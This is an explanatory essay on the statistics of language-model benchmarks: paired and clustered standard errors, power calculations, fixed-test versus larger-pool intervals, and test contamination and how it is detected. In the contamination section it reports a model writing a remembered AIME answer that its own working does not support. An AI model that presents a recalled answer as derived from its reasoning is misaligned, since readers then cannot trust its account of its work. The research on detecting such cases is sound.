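If two models took different tests, the standard error of the gap between them would be √( SE_A² + SE_B² ). When they take the same test, one can subtract their scores on each question and treat the differences as the data. With dᵢ for the difference on question i and d̄ for the average difference:

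paired standard error = √( [ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ] / n )

Suppose model A solves 24 of the 30 AIME questions and model B solves 21, a gap of 10 points. They agree on 25 questions, A alone solves four and B alone solves one. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of about 11 points, but the paired formula gives about 7, because the 25 questions on which the models agree contribute very little variance. The gap is still not significant, because the models differ on only five questions and a four-to-one split among five is not unusual.

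The same quantity can be written with the correlation r between the two models' scores:

paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

A reader who has both models' standard errors and the correlation between their question scores can test the gap without the full data, so Miller asks authors to publish the correlation. Anthropic reports that it is usually between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests. For two models with equal standard errors, pairing then makes the standard error of the gap 16% to 45% smaller. With pairing, two models that score about 80% on AIME in a single run would need a gap of roughly 11 to 17 points to differ significantly, rather than 20.

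If the questions come in clusters, one applies the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores.

Pairing works especially well when combined with repeated answers. It removes the variation that comes from question difficulty shared by both models, but it can't remove run noise, because the two models' random draws are independent. Averaging over many answers reduces run noise. Wang gives an example for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, with models that score about 50%. Without either technique, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant. Either technique alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models.

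### Galleon and Dreadnought

Miller applies the framework to two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, with invented scores on three real tests. A company wants to use one for programming and mathematics. The totals seem to favour Dreadnought, which scores higher on two of the three tests, by slightly wider margins than Galleon's lead on the other.

| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead | Paired standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
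|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

(The paper prints Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7% in one table and 86.7% in another. The stated difference of 3.1 points fits 86.7%.)

Only the interval for MATH excludes zero, so Galleon's lead there is the only difference that chance does not easily explain. It is also the smallest difference, but MATH has the most questions. Dreadnought's lead on HumanEval is larger but amounts to about five tasks out of 164. The printed standard error for the HumanEval difference, 2.1 points, is slightly too small. The paper's own standard errors for the two models, 3.2 and 3.0 points, with a correlation of 0.64, give 2.6. The corrected interval is wider but still includes zero.

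Clustering can change whether a lead counts as significant. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. With the clustered and paired formula, Dreadnought's lead of 2.7 points is 1.6 standard errors, too small to count as significant. Treating the questions as independent would put the lead at about 2.3 standard errors even without pairing, enough to count as significant.

Pairing doesn't change any of the three conclusions. Galleon's lead on MATH is significant with or without pairing, and Dreadnought's lead on HumanEval isn't significant either way. In this example, adjusting for clustering and simply checking the standard errors affect the conclusions more.

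Miller writes that a careful analyst would tend to conclude the opposite of what the totals suggest. That seems fair for mathematics in English but goes too far for programming, because a gap that is not significant may still be real. The HumanEval interval runs from Galleon being 1 point better to Dreadnought being 7 points better, so a company that mostly wants a programming model would still have some reason to prefer Dreadnought.

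### More than two models

Miller's formulas compare two models at a time, but a results table may contain a dozen. Each test at the usual threshold has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models, so the chance of at least one false difference grows with the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared to differ significantly in 19% of the simulations.

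The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It brought the rate of false findings down to about 4%. Another option is to start with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a single test of whether the models differ at all, and compare pairs only if it finds a difference. The rate of false findings for that first test was 5%.

Mandujano Reyes then applied the methods to six older open models of about 7 billion parameters, using 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and three did afterwards. One of those three was so close to the threshold that a second, equally defensible method found no significant difference. Comparing the models question by question reduced the standard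 errors by about a fifth but did not change how many pairs differed significantly. A leaderboard of 20 models would have 190 pairs, so its corrected threshold would be far stricter.

### How small a gap a test can detect

Researchers can use the same formulas to decide whether an evaluation is worth running. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference, and statisticians usually aim for 80%.

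If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, the observed gap will fall short of it about half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors wider, or 2.8 in all. Miller turns this into a formula for the number of questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

Here δ is the gap one wants to detect. ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' solve rates, so it is small if the same questions are hard for both. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances due to randomness in each model's answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. One can estimate the variances from earlier results.

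Miller's example assumes that ω² is 1/9 and that there is no run noise. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000.

The value of 1/9 is a mistake. Miller derives it from two models whose solve rates each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. Those figures give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. A value of 1/9 would require a correlation of 1/3. Including run noise raises the requirement by much more than this correction lowers it. If each model gives one answer per question and σ² is 1/6 for both, as in Miller's earlier illustration, detecting the same 3-point gap takes nearly 3,900 questions, even with the 1/9 left uncorrected.

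Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest gap that a test of a given size can detect with 80% power. Miller calculates that, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The table shows our own calculations for AIME and MATH, using the same illustrative variances (ω² of 1/9 and σ² of 1/6).

| Test | Questions | 1 answer each | 4 answers each | 64 answers each |
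|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 34 points | 23 points | 17 points |
| AIME, two years | 60 | 24 points | 16 points | 12 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 8.4 points | 5.5 points | 4.3 points |
| MATH, full test set | 5,000 | 2.6 points | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |

On one year of AIME with a single run, a difference between two models would have to be about 34 points to be detected reliably. With 64 runs, the threshold falls to 17 points. Further runs would barely help, because almost all the remaining noise comes from the sampling of questions. With the corrected ω² of 1/12, the two thresholds would be 33 and 15 points.

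The single-run figure is probably too pessimistic for real models. In Miller's illustration, the two models' right and wrong answers have a correlation of about 0.1, while Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. Wang found that on many tests the paired standard error of the gap between two models is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, the detectable gap for models near 50% on 30 questions is about 26 points.

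The figures for AIME are all approximate. The illustrative variances are for models that average 50%, and two models 34 points apart can't both average 50%. Models near 100% have much smaller variances, but also little room for a gap. The formula also relies on the normal approximation, which is rough with 30 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) advises against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

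## The case for treating the test as fixed

Running a model 64 times on one year of AIME removes nearly all the run noise, but Miller's interval stays wide because there are still only 30 questions. On another view, the interval should reflect only run noise if the aim is to measure how well the model does on that year's test. Everyone who evaluates a model on AIME 2026 uses the same 30 questions, so the choice of questions adds no error to that measurement.

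### When there is no larger population

Economists have had the same argument about data on American states. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) imagine a researcher who has figures for all 50 states and compares the averages of two groups. The researcher knows the difference exactly, so its standard error should be zero. In practice, researchers report standard errors that treat the 50 states as a random sample from an infinite population of possible states. Abadie and colleagues object that the method then determines what the researcher is studying. They prefer to define the target first and then choose a standard error to match.

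Their formulas also cover the case in between, where a sample takes n units from a real population of N. The sampling variance is then multiplied by 1 − n/N. MATH-500 contains 500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, so the factor is 0.9. For a model that scores 80% and has no run noise, the margin for its score on the full test shrinks from 3.5 points to 3.3. An AIME evaluation uses all 30 of the year's questions, so the factor is zero.

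Even if the test is treated as fixed, a standard error of zero would be wrong for most language models. Abadie and colleagues point out that some uncertainty remains even with complete data if the question is causal. For example, a state either has a high minimum wage or it doesn't, so nobody can observe its earnings under both policies. Run noise, the variation in a model's answers between runs, is a rough counterpart in benchmarks, because an evaluator with all 30 questions still sees only a few of the answers the model could have given.

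The larger-pool view also assumes that a test's questions are drawn at random. That assumption needs some justification, since AIME's organisers, for example, choose its problems on purpose. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) discusses how social scientists generalise from a sample to a population. The abstract of the 2012 edition calls inference from convenience samples, the data that happen to be at hand, "a risky business" without a deep understanding of how the data arose.

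Newer tests have the same difficulty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site. These were all the eligible problems from a certain period, not a random sample, and the researchers call it an idealisation to read their results as estimates for a larger pool of problems.

### Choosing the target

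Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, sets out the choice of estimand most explicitly. A model has a solve rate on each question, so it has 30 solve rates on AIME. On the fixed-test view, the estimand is a summary of those rates, such as their average, while on the larger-pool view it is the same summary for all the questions that might have been on the test.

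When the target is a model's performance on a fixed set of problems, a repeat evaluation would use the same problems, so Ye does not count differences in their difficulty as sampling noise. Ye doesn't claim that this target is always right. It suits a report on a published benchmark, a comparison of two models on the same problems, or an audit of a particular set of questions. When the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks, the target is performance on the larger pool.

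This advice differs most clearly from Miller's when researchers compare two models on the same problems. Miller's paired comparison cancels out the difficulty that the two models share, but it still counts as noise whether the chosen problems happen to suit one model's strengths more than the other's. With Ye's fixed target, those strengths are part of what the test measures.

Ye applied the fixed target to two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Other researchers had made the second from the first by reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards right answers. Ye used 128 answers from each model to each of 1,060 mathematics problems, including AIME 2024, to estimate the share of problems that each model solves at least half the time. The 95% intervals were 56.9% to 65.3% for the original model and 67.0% to 72.4% for the retrained one, and the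 interval for the difference was 1.5 to 15.6 points. Ye concludes that the retrained model does better by this measure on this benchmark, but draws no general lesson about reinforcement learning from one pair of models.

Some quantities are hard to estimate even when the questions are fixed. Ye also asked what share of the problems each model could ever solve. The original model solved 89.1% of them at least once and the retrained one 87.1%, but the upper limit on the share each could ever solve was 100%, because a model that fails a problem 128 times may still have a small chance of solving it.

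### One set of runs, two intervals

A model might always solve 20 of 30 questions, never solve four, and solve each of the remaining six half the time. Its average score is (20 + 3)/30, or 76.7%. An evaluator who runs it 64 times and averages the scores gets very close to that figure.

For the fixed test, only the six uncertain questions contribute any noise. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per answer, and the other 24 have none, so the average over all 30 questions is 0.05. Dividing by the number of graded answers gives the squared standard error:

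0.05 / (30 × 64) = 0.000026

The standard error is about 0.5 points and the 95% interval is plus or minus 1 point.

For a larger pool, the differences between questions count too. The solve rates are 1, 0 and 0.5, and their variance around the average of 0.767 is about 0.133. The calculation becomes:

(0.133 + 0.05/64) / 30 = 0.0045

This gives a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval of plus or minus 13 points. Both calculations use the same data. The table also shows the pooled interval, which treats every graded answer as if it came from a separate question.

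| Runs | Fixed test | Pooled answers | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8 | ±15 | ±15 |
| 4 | ±4 | ±7.6 | ±14 |
| 64 | ±1 | ±1.9 | ±13 |

With several runs, the pooled interval is nearly twice as wide as it should be for the fixed test, whatever the number of runs, because it includes the lasting differences between questions as if they were run noise. For the larger pool of questions it is too narrow, and increasingly so as runs are added.

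Real models show errors of about this size. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times per problem with each of two prompts, and could analyse 99 of their 100 problems. For the typical model, the pooled interval was 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set and 2.05 times too narrow for new problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about four in five problems, so most of the variation lay between problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the typical model's interval for new problems by only 14%, whereas five runs cut the interval for the fixed set by more than half.

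Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3. They warn that run noise may make up a larger share at the higher temperatures many evaluators use.

An evaluator needs at least two runs to calculate the ±8 in the first row, because a single right answer could come from a question the model always solves or from one it solves half the time. With only one run, the ordinary formula's ±15 is a safe but wide substitute. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with two or three runs to measure the two kinds of noise before deciding whether to do more.

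### MathArena's simulation

The MathArena team publishes pooled intervals based on four answers to each question. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how they checked this choice of interval by simulation, because evaluating each model many times would have been too expensive. They took solve rates from an item response model, which predicts them from each model's ability and each question's characteristics, and treated these rates as the truth. They then kept the questions fixed, simulated 1,000 new evaluations with four answers per question, and counted how often each of five kinds of 95% interval contained the true average.

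| Interval | How it measures noise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled normal | Standard formula applied to all the answers together | 95.99% |
| Wilson | Same answers, with a formula that keeps some width at 0% and 100% | 98.83% |
| Question plug-in | Run noise estimated from the four answers to each question | 87.75% |
| Smoothed plug-in | The same, after adding half a right and half a wrong answer to each question | 98.54% |
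| Question SD | Spread of the question averages, as in Miller's method | 96.80% |

The team kept the pooled normal interval because its coverage was closest to 95%.

The 95.99% coverage is lower than the worked example would suggest. For that model, a pooled interval from four runs is nearly twice as wide as necessary and would contain the fixed-test average more than 99.9% of the time. The 95.99% probably combines intervals that are too wide with others that are far too narrow. If a model gets all 120 AIME answers right, its pooled normal interval has no width and misses any true average below 100%. The Wilson interval uses the same answers but still has some width, and its coverage was nearly 99%. Good overall coverage therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage for a particular model, especially one near the top of the table.

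The question plug-in interval estimates the right quantity for a fixed test, and its poor result can be partly corrected. Without a correction, a variance calculated from only four answers is a quarter too low on average, which makes the interval about 13% too narrow. Zhou and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying the variance by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of runs. The MathArena team didn't include that version among the five.

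The simulation's results also depend on the item response model. If real solve rates are closer to 0 and 1 than the fitted ones, the simulation underestimates how much wider than necessary the pooled interval is.

The simulation used the same questions throughout, so it can't show how well any of these intervals would predict performance on another contest. In the worked example, the pooled interval would contain the average over the larger pool of questions only about 72% of the time with four runs, and about 22% of the time with 64. This is why Miller rejects pooling when the goal is to estimate that average.

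The team's practice suggests they care about more than the fixed questions. They keep adding new contests, and they write that their proof-based contests, which have six to 12 problems each, are too small to compare models reliably. If they cared only about those problems, even six would be sufficient for a reliable comparison with enough runs, although grading so many proofs would be expensive.

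### Predicting a repeat evaluation

Someone who wants to know whether a published score will hold up when another team reruns the test needs a prediction interval, a range for a future result. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, propose this one:

x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here x̄ is the average score over n runs, s is the standard deviation of scores across runs, and n′ is the number of runs in the future evaluation. The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96 and is larger when there are few runs (3.18 for four). If both evaluations use the same number of runs, the interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the corresponding confidence interval.

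For the model in the worked example, an evaluator who has done 64 runs can predict the average of another 64 to within about 1.4 points. After four runs, the margin for the average of another four is typically around 9 points. It would be 5.7 points if the evaluator knew the run noise exactly, and most of the difference comes from estimating the standard deviation from only four scores.

Recording the result for each question gives a much more precise estimate of run noise from the same runs. Wang simulates five runs of a 100-question test in which the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. An estimate based on the five total scores is about 500 times as variable as one that measures the noise within each question and averages the results. The more precise method assumes that random variation in the model's results is independent across questions, and a fault that affected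 a whole run would break that assumption.

Blackwell and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and the other with 5,760. They repeated most evaluations up to 30 times and recommend adding runs until the prediction interval is less than one percentage point wide. On the large test, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo met that threshold within four runs. On the small test at default settings, two of the six had not met it after 30.

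They also recommend a temperature of 0 with a fixed random seed, and found that more than three runs were then rarely necessary. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it can increase question noise. This matters less if the questions are fixed, but changing the settings can still change what is being measured. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the large test, for example, rose from 55% to 59% when the settings changed.

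One of their results shows how a fixed-test comparison can be useful. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the small test 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%, a statistically significant difference of less than one question. This suggests that the two services weren't running the model in quite the same way, not that the model knows more about directions when OpenAI hosts it. The choice of questions hardly matters for detecting that kind of difference.

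### Wang's objection

Wang accepts that accounting for run noise is enough when people care about a specific set of questions. One example is a driving theory test whose questions are all public, so that learning those questions is the goal. Another is a famous open problem in mathematics, where a solution counts even though the sample is a single question.

Wang argues that most benchmarks are different because people use them to judge an underlying ability. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Both models are deterministic, so every rerun gives the same scores, and the confidence interval has zero width if the test is treated as fixed. But if a model has an even chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, its total would vary by about five from one set of 100 to another. A lead of two questions is therefore weak evidence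 that B has greater ability.

Wang extends the criticism to training curves, which plot a model's score on the same test as training proceeds. One model can score clearly higher than another at every step because it happens to suit those questions. Wang also calls the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks with fewer than 100 questions, incorrect because they include only run noise. The objection matters less when run noise is much larger than question noise, because an interval that includes only run noise is then almost as wide as one that includes both. Wang accepts training curves as evidence in that case.

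The argument is convincing for AIME. People quote AIME scores to show that a model is good at mathematics, and hardly anyone needs to know how it will do on the same 30 problems again, since the answers are public. The model's mathematical ability is still uncertain even though the organisers chose the problems deliberately.

The organisers' deliberate choice of problems does make the size of that uncertainty harder to know. The ±13 in the worked example is what random drawing would produce, and nobody has measured the actual figure for AIME. If the organisers balance the topics each year, successive papers may be more alike than random draws, but an unusually hard paper could move the score further than the formula allows. So ±13 is a rough guide to how much the score would vary on similar problems, while ±1 leaves out the differences between problems.

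### Which claims each interval supports

Suppose a second model has the same solve rates as the model in the worked example, except that it always fails one of the 20 questions the first model always solves. It averages 73.3%, which is 3.3 points lower. After 64 runs of each model, the interval for the gap on these 30 questions is plus or minus 1.4 points, so the first model is clearly better on this test. If the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool, the paired interval is plus or minus 6.7 points because the whole lead comes from one question, so the first model may not be better across the pool.

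| Claim after 64 runs | Noise to include | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The model averages 76.7% on these 30 questions | Its run noise | ±1.0 |
| Another 64 runs will give about the same average | Run noise in both sets of runs | ±1.4 |
| It beats the rival by 3.3 points on these questions | Both models' run noise | ±1.4 |
| It would average 76.7% on similar questions | Run noise and question noise | ±13 |
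| It would beat the rival by 3.3 points on similar questions | Both kinds, compared question by question | ±6.7 |

A fixed-test interval is also suitable for checking whether a software update has changed a model's results, or whether another laboratory has reproduced a score. A claim that one model is better at competition mathematics needs the wider interval and some reason to think that the test resembles the problems the reader has in mind.

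An evaluator doesn't have to choose one target for every reader. Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing the two parts of the variance next to the score. In the worked example, these are 0.05 for run noise and 0.133 for differences between questions. A reader can use them, along with the number of questions and runs, to calculate either interval.

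## The case that leaked questions matter more than noise

The intervals for a fixed test and for a larger pool of questions differ greatly in width, but both are centred on the wrong number if the model has already learned the answers. On this view, sampling error is the smaller problem, at least for old and popular tests such as MATH.

### How test questions reach training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, where researchers also publish benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common ways test questions get into training data. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or pick up blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that discuss the questions. The question-and-answer data used later to teach a model to follow instructions may include items that resemble the benchmark. Some developers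 may also add test questions on purpose to raise their models' leaderboard rankings.

Synthetic text adds to the problem because developers often have an older model write practice problems or worked solutions for a newer one, and the older model may reproduce test questions in different words. When Anthropic investigated the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, it found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models had passed through its filters.

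A test can also leak without any of its text entering the training data. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) count it as contamination when developers use a benchmark to tune training settings or choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer has ten versions with the same solve rates as the model in the previous section's worked example, which averages 76.7% on AIME. If the developer runs each version once and publishes the best score, that score will be about 6 points too high on average. Rerunning the winning version would expose this error, because their scores differ only by luck. But if the winner really suits those 30 questions better than the other versions do, rerunning it won't remove the advantage, which will shrink only on a different contest.

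Models with web search can find answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic flagged correct answers from runs in which Claude may have found the solution online. Its staff reviewed them by hand and marked the confirmed cases as incorrect.

### Memorising a question and preparing for a type

A model that has memorised a solution word for word may be unable to solve a slightly different problem. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum, but the gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

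This kind of memory was also sensitive to sampling temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, and those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of about two. One unlikely token can make a model depart from a memorised text, and a long solution gives more chances for this to happen. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and bigger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 copies may not apply to commercial models.

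Other knowledge of a test still helps a model when the questions are reworded. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four plausible values to choose from and no public information about which one was right. Singh then trained two versions of each of two models, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that every task could be compared with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 2.8 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded or restructured. The effect could carry over because the altered tasks still depended on the same private fact. The same applies to a question that is reworded but keeps its answer.

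Preparing for a type of question is different again. A student who works through 20 years of AIME papers learns which tricks recur, and usually does better on the next paper. Models can do the same, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports experiments in which altered copies of test questions helped almost as much as clean practice data from the same subject. A score raised this way is a fair measure of skill at AIME-style problems, since the gain carries over to next year's contest, but it exaggerates the model's ability in mathematics generally.

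### Why no standard error reveals a leak

A standard error measures only variance. The total error in an estimate also includes bias, which pushes every repetition in the same direction:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, write the bias from leaks as

Δ = s_B − s₀

where s_B is the model's average score on questions like those in the benchmark, and s₀ is what it would average if contamination were removed as far as possible. Repeated runs give a better estimate of the first term but no information about the second.

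Suppose that, without any leaks, a model always solves 18 of 30 questions, never solves four, solves five half the time and solves the remaining three 40% of the time. It averages 72.3%. Now those last three questions leak, and the model solves them every time. The gain is

3 × (1.0 − 0.4) / 30 = 0.06

so the average rises by 6 points to 78.3%, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

| Runs | Average score | Standard error (run noise) | Typical distance from 72.3% |
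|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 78.3% | 1.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 64 | 78.3% | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |

After 64 runs, the fixed-test interval is 77.4% to 79.2%, which excludes the leak-free average. The leak also makes the score look more precise, because results on the three leaked questions no longer vary from run to run. The standard error for a single run is 3.7 points, but it would be 4.7 without the leak.

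Miller's larger-pool interval would extend about 13 points either side, which would include 72.3%, but it would still be centred on 78.3%. Adding questions narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias if the same share of the new questions has leaked. Leaks raise the expected score by the leaked share multiplied by the rise in solve rate on those questions. If the solve rate on a tenth of the questions rises from 40% to 100%, the gain is 6 points on a test of any size. The next table applies this to a model that scores 80% in a single run and would average 74% without the leaks.

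| Test | Questions | Standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 7.3 points | about 87% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 points | about 8% |
| MATH, full test set | 5,000 | 0.6 points | practically 0% |

Leaked questions therefore do the most damage to the tests that look the most precise. A bias of 6 points is slightly smaller than the sampling error on one year of AIME questions, but ten times the sampling error on the full MATH test.

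Comparing two models question by question helps only if the leak benefits both equally. If one model has seen the questions and the other hasn't, the full 6 points are included in the difference between their scores. Pairing then narrows the interval around a false lead, which makes that lead more likely to pass a significance test.

The bias also has a limit. A model that would solve 97% of the questions unaided can gain at most 3 points, so leaks matter less for models that have mastered a test. But we can't tell from a score of 97% whether a model has mastered the test or benefited from leaks.

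### Looking for leaks

The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to search the training data for them, which normally only the developer can do. Anthropic used three filters for Claude Opus 4.5. One removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. Another split the text into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens and removed any document that shared more than 40% of them with a benchmark. The third looked for canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that benchmark authors add to their files so that developers can find and exclude those files.

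AIME material got through because changes in formatting and wording defeat this kind of matching. Surface matching doesn't easily catch translations either, as *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) points out. Canary strings work only if people copy them along with the material. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ornithologists discussing the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds. Their conversation contains the answer but probably not the original wording or the string.

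Anthropic noticed the AIME leak in the model's replies. One question asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Claude's working led to 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671, but it wrote 237, the correct answer. This mismatch is strong evidence that the model remembered that answer, but it does not show how many others it remembered, because no mismatch appears when the model's reasoning is also correct. Anthropic published a score of 92.77% on AIME 2025 with a warning that contamination may have inflated it.

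Outsiders can give a model the first part of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tried a version of this on 11 open models whose training data is known. They supplied 50 tokens of each text and measured how much of the next 50 the model reproduced before its first mistake. Given one dataset the model had seen and one it hadn't, this method scores the seen one higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most text appears too rarely in training for a model to recite it, so a failed completion is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the text. A model can also complete formulaic text it hasn't seen, because such text is easy to predict.

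Lau and colleagues' own method checks whether showing the model similar documents first helps it predict selected words. The extra context tends to help with unfamiliar text and interfere with memorised text. The method raised the figure from 73% to 95%. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so the method may partly have detected differences in the text unrelated to memorisation. The researchers call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

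Statistical detectors that use the model's token probabilities are no more reliable on small tests. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

| Method | How it looks for a leak | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the test with similar text the model has never seen | Mistook other differences between the two sets for a leak |
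| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Generates artificial text for the comparison | A few thousand examples were too few to generate realistic text |
| CoDeC | Checks whether other examples from the test make the model less confident | Gave high scores to seen and unseen parts of the same dataset |

The first method did well when its comparison set was unseen and closely matched. But its final test used at least 1,000 texts, and AIME has only 30 questions a year. Training after the initial stage can also erase the probability signals these detectors rely on, according to *Beyond the Black Box*.

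Song and colleagues instead have copies of a model rewrite each question, leaving out some information and adding irrelevant material, and another copy answers from the rewrites alone. Several models scored higher this way than when the question was passed on in full. The researchers interpret this as a sign that scattered clues helped the models recall the answer from memory. But with only 100 questions, some of the gains could easily be due to chance, especially since the researchers tried different numbers of rewriters. The copies may also have partly solved the problems while rewriting them.

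### Comparing scores by date

Researchers can use contest dates to check for leaked questions without access to the model's internals. If a model scores much better on contests held before its release than on later ones, it may have been trained on the older questions.

AIME 2025 might be harder than AIME 2024, so Balunovic and colleagues compared the models with human contestants. They paired the scores that gave a student the same rank in each year, and used these pairs as the expected scores for a model. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 scores would predict, which the researchers took as evidence of contamination.

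The adjustment assumes that a paper harder for students is harder for models to the same degree. The adjustment also can't remove sampling error. For a model that averages 80% with one run on each year's paper, the difference between the years needs to be about 20 points to be significant. More runs help only a little, and comparing results question by question is impossible because the two papers have different questions. A gap that appears in many models is more convincing, but the models aren't independent evidence, since they all took the same two papers.

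Even new questions can resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found problems similar to eight of the 30 in AIME 2025. They judged that these eight were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. Still, a model released before the contest could have been trained on problems closely resembling more than a quarter of those in it.

### From finding a leak to measuring it

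Even a perfect detector would show only that a model had seen a question, not whether the model would have solved it anyway, which determines the bias. Singh could measure the effect of exposure because the experiment controlled which version learned which answers. The effect varied more than threefold between combinations of model and task, so no standard correction can be subtracted from a contaminated score.

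Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how a developer can check for memorised answers. For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a model estimate how likely it was that each solution came from memory, and recalculated the scores without the tasks above a cut-off. It repeated this with many cut-offs, because any single one would be arbitrary. At the main cut-off, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Memorised code is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, but the check could miss a solution that Mythos Preview remembered and wrote out differently.

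Most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, were in Anthropic's training data. Staff wrote variants of similar difficulty and the model scored no lower on them, so Anthropic reported the CharXiv score. The training data also contained many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on university exams and textbooks. Few of those questions had natural variants, so Anthropic had no good way to estimate the effect of the leak and omitted the result.

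### New, hidden and replaced questions

To limit contamination, MathArena tests models on contests within hours or days of the event. The organisers check the problems for originality beforehand, and anyone can inspect them afterwards. Models released after a contest may have been trained on its problems, so MathArena marks those models. Few contests a year are hard enough for the best models. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues expected that answer-only contests might be saturated as early as 2026, and they were.

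A test stays useful for longer if its questions are kept secret, as they are for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But outsiders then can't check the questions or reproduce the scores, and Balunovic and colleagues object that only some organisations have been given access to such tests. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because running a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers. And if a developer sees the scores of many versions of a model and keeps the best one, this selection can inflate the result even if nobody has read the questions.

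Writing hard questions is expensive as well. Humanity's Last Exam needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract contributors.

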